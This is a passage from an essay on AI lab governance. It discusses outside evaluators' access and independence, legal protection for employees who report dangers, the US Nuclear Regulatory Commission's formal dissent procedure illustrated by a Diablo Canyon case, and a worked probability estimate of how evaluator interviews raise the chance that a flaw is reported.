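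OpenAI then dismissed the three researchers, including its technical contact for the evaluator METR. In October, OpenAI said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. Those contracts would have to show which systems evaluators can access, whether they can talk to staff without a manager present, whether they can publish their findings, and who can end the arrangement.

OpenAI had already worked closely with outsiders on the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak and colleagues ranked that investigation, and the company's work with external auditors over the summer, among their proudest achievements, and wrote that it had helped alert the world to the realities of the most advanced AI. Two of them had worked on the investigation, so they were partly praising their own work. The investigation also examined an incident that had already happened, whereas an evaluator with ongoing access might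 notice a problem before it did harm.

Outsiders have also found incidents that OpenAI had not announced. According to Koch, the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face did, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until external investigators discovered it. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and was arguing for stronger laws, but the order of events is easy to check.

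Evaluators give employees someone to report to whom the leader did not appoint, though a lab that chooses its evaluator can choose an undemanding one. SB 53 lists the people to whom a covered employee may safely report a danger, but neither that list nor the federal bill's includes private evaluators. An employee who told METR about the chatbot would therefore have less legal protection than one who told a member of Congress who knew nothing about AI. Gitau and colleagues also want protection for the evaluators' own staff, who may notice that a lab is reporting its test results selectively. Evaluators generally can't delay a release except by threatening to publish their findings.

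State law could make evaluators more independent of the labs they examine. In September 2026 California became the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, to create a framework for independent AI verification, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). These frameworks could help set standards for who may call themselves independent, but they would help a worried tester less unless the rules also let her speak to the verifier safely.

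### Formal dissent at the US nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has had a formal procedure for dissent for decades. An employee who disagrees with an established agency position, and has failed to settle the matter informally, can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel, usually of three people who were not involved in the original decision, then reviews it. The employee can propose candidates for one of the seats. The panel reports to a senior manager, who must give the employee a written decision. The employee can appeal that decision to the agency's top official. A summary of the outcome is normally public.

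Michael Peck, formerly the senior inspector for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion in July 2013. New research suggested that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and Peck argued that it should close until its operator could show that the equipment would survive. The NRC rejected his opinion in May 2014 and his appeal that September, holding that the plant was safe and that he had misread the licence. The reactors kept running throughout. Peck remained employed by the agency and was by then teaching at its training centre.

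Peck got a reasoned reply from people who had studied his objection, which an AI lab's tester might never get. But the final answer took 14 months, and he didn't get a pause while he waited. At an AI lab, the model would by then have been on sale for over a year, and the lab would probably have replaced it. A lab that copied the procedure would need to complete it within days and hold the release until then.

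NRC employees use the procedure only a few times in a typical year. It seldom overturns a decision outright, though a panel that rejects the main complaint may still recommend improvements. The low number could mean that staff settle most disputes informally, or that they are afraid to dissent formally. The agency's own surveys have found employees who feared that formal dissent would harm their careers, even though the agency forbids retaliation and federal law protects its staff. In 2016 seven of its electrical engineers instead used a petition process meant for the public to demand action on a flaw in reactors' power supplies.

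The NRC regulates safety and earns nothing by keeping a reactor running, and its staff are civil servants with secure jobs. If they hesitate to use a well-established procedure for dissent, AI lab researchers who own shares whose value depends on the next release are likely to hesitate more.

### When nobody inside is willing to speak

Channels and legal protections help only if someone makes a report, and leader-centric hiring can leave a lab with people who would never think of going over a manager's head. The channel may also affect whom managers hire. In Friebel and Raith's model, managers who fear what an able subordinate might tell their superiors hire weaker candidates.

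Outsiders with good access can partly make up for this, because answering a question takes less courage than starting a complaint. The earlier calculation of ten reviewers shows how much this could matter. Suppose each has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, and that one who notices it has a 10% chance of raising it unprompted but a 50% chance of admitting it when an evaluator asks in private. If the lab waits for volunteers, the chance that anyone raises the flaw is 26%. If an evaluator interviews just four of the ten, the chance that she hears about it is

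1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.5)⁴ ≈ 48%.

The result depends on who picks the four interviewees. If the chief executive's allies choose people who would be no more candid in an interview than in a meeting, the chance falls to 11%. An evaluator should therefore draw names at random from a full staff list.

The evaluator can also look for the flaw herself. If she has a 40% chance of spotting it in the lab's test records, she is more likely to raise it than ten timid reviewers are together, and the chance that either she or one of them raises it is 56%. This assumes that the records exist, that she can read all of them, and that her chance of finding the flaw doesn't depend on theirs. The last assumption would be wrong if she had trained at the same lab and shared its blind spots.

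Outside evaluators still need insiders to tell them which experiment went strangely and which file explains it, because a lab produces far more records than a few visitors can read. Korbak did that kind of job for METR. A lab could comply fully with an access agreement and still frustrate its evaluators by giving the job to someone who answers each question accurately but volunteers nothing. Evaluators are also present only some of the time, while a tester who sits with the engineers may hear about a bad design months before there is anything to inspect.

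A lab that has both protected channels and evaluators who interview staff can manage with fewer brave employees, but its employees still have to be competent. An evaluator can persuade a frightened tester to talk about a flaw she has seen. If the tester was hired for her loyalty and never recognised the flaw, the interview won't reveal it.
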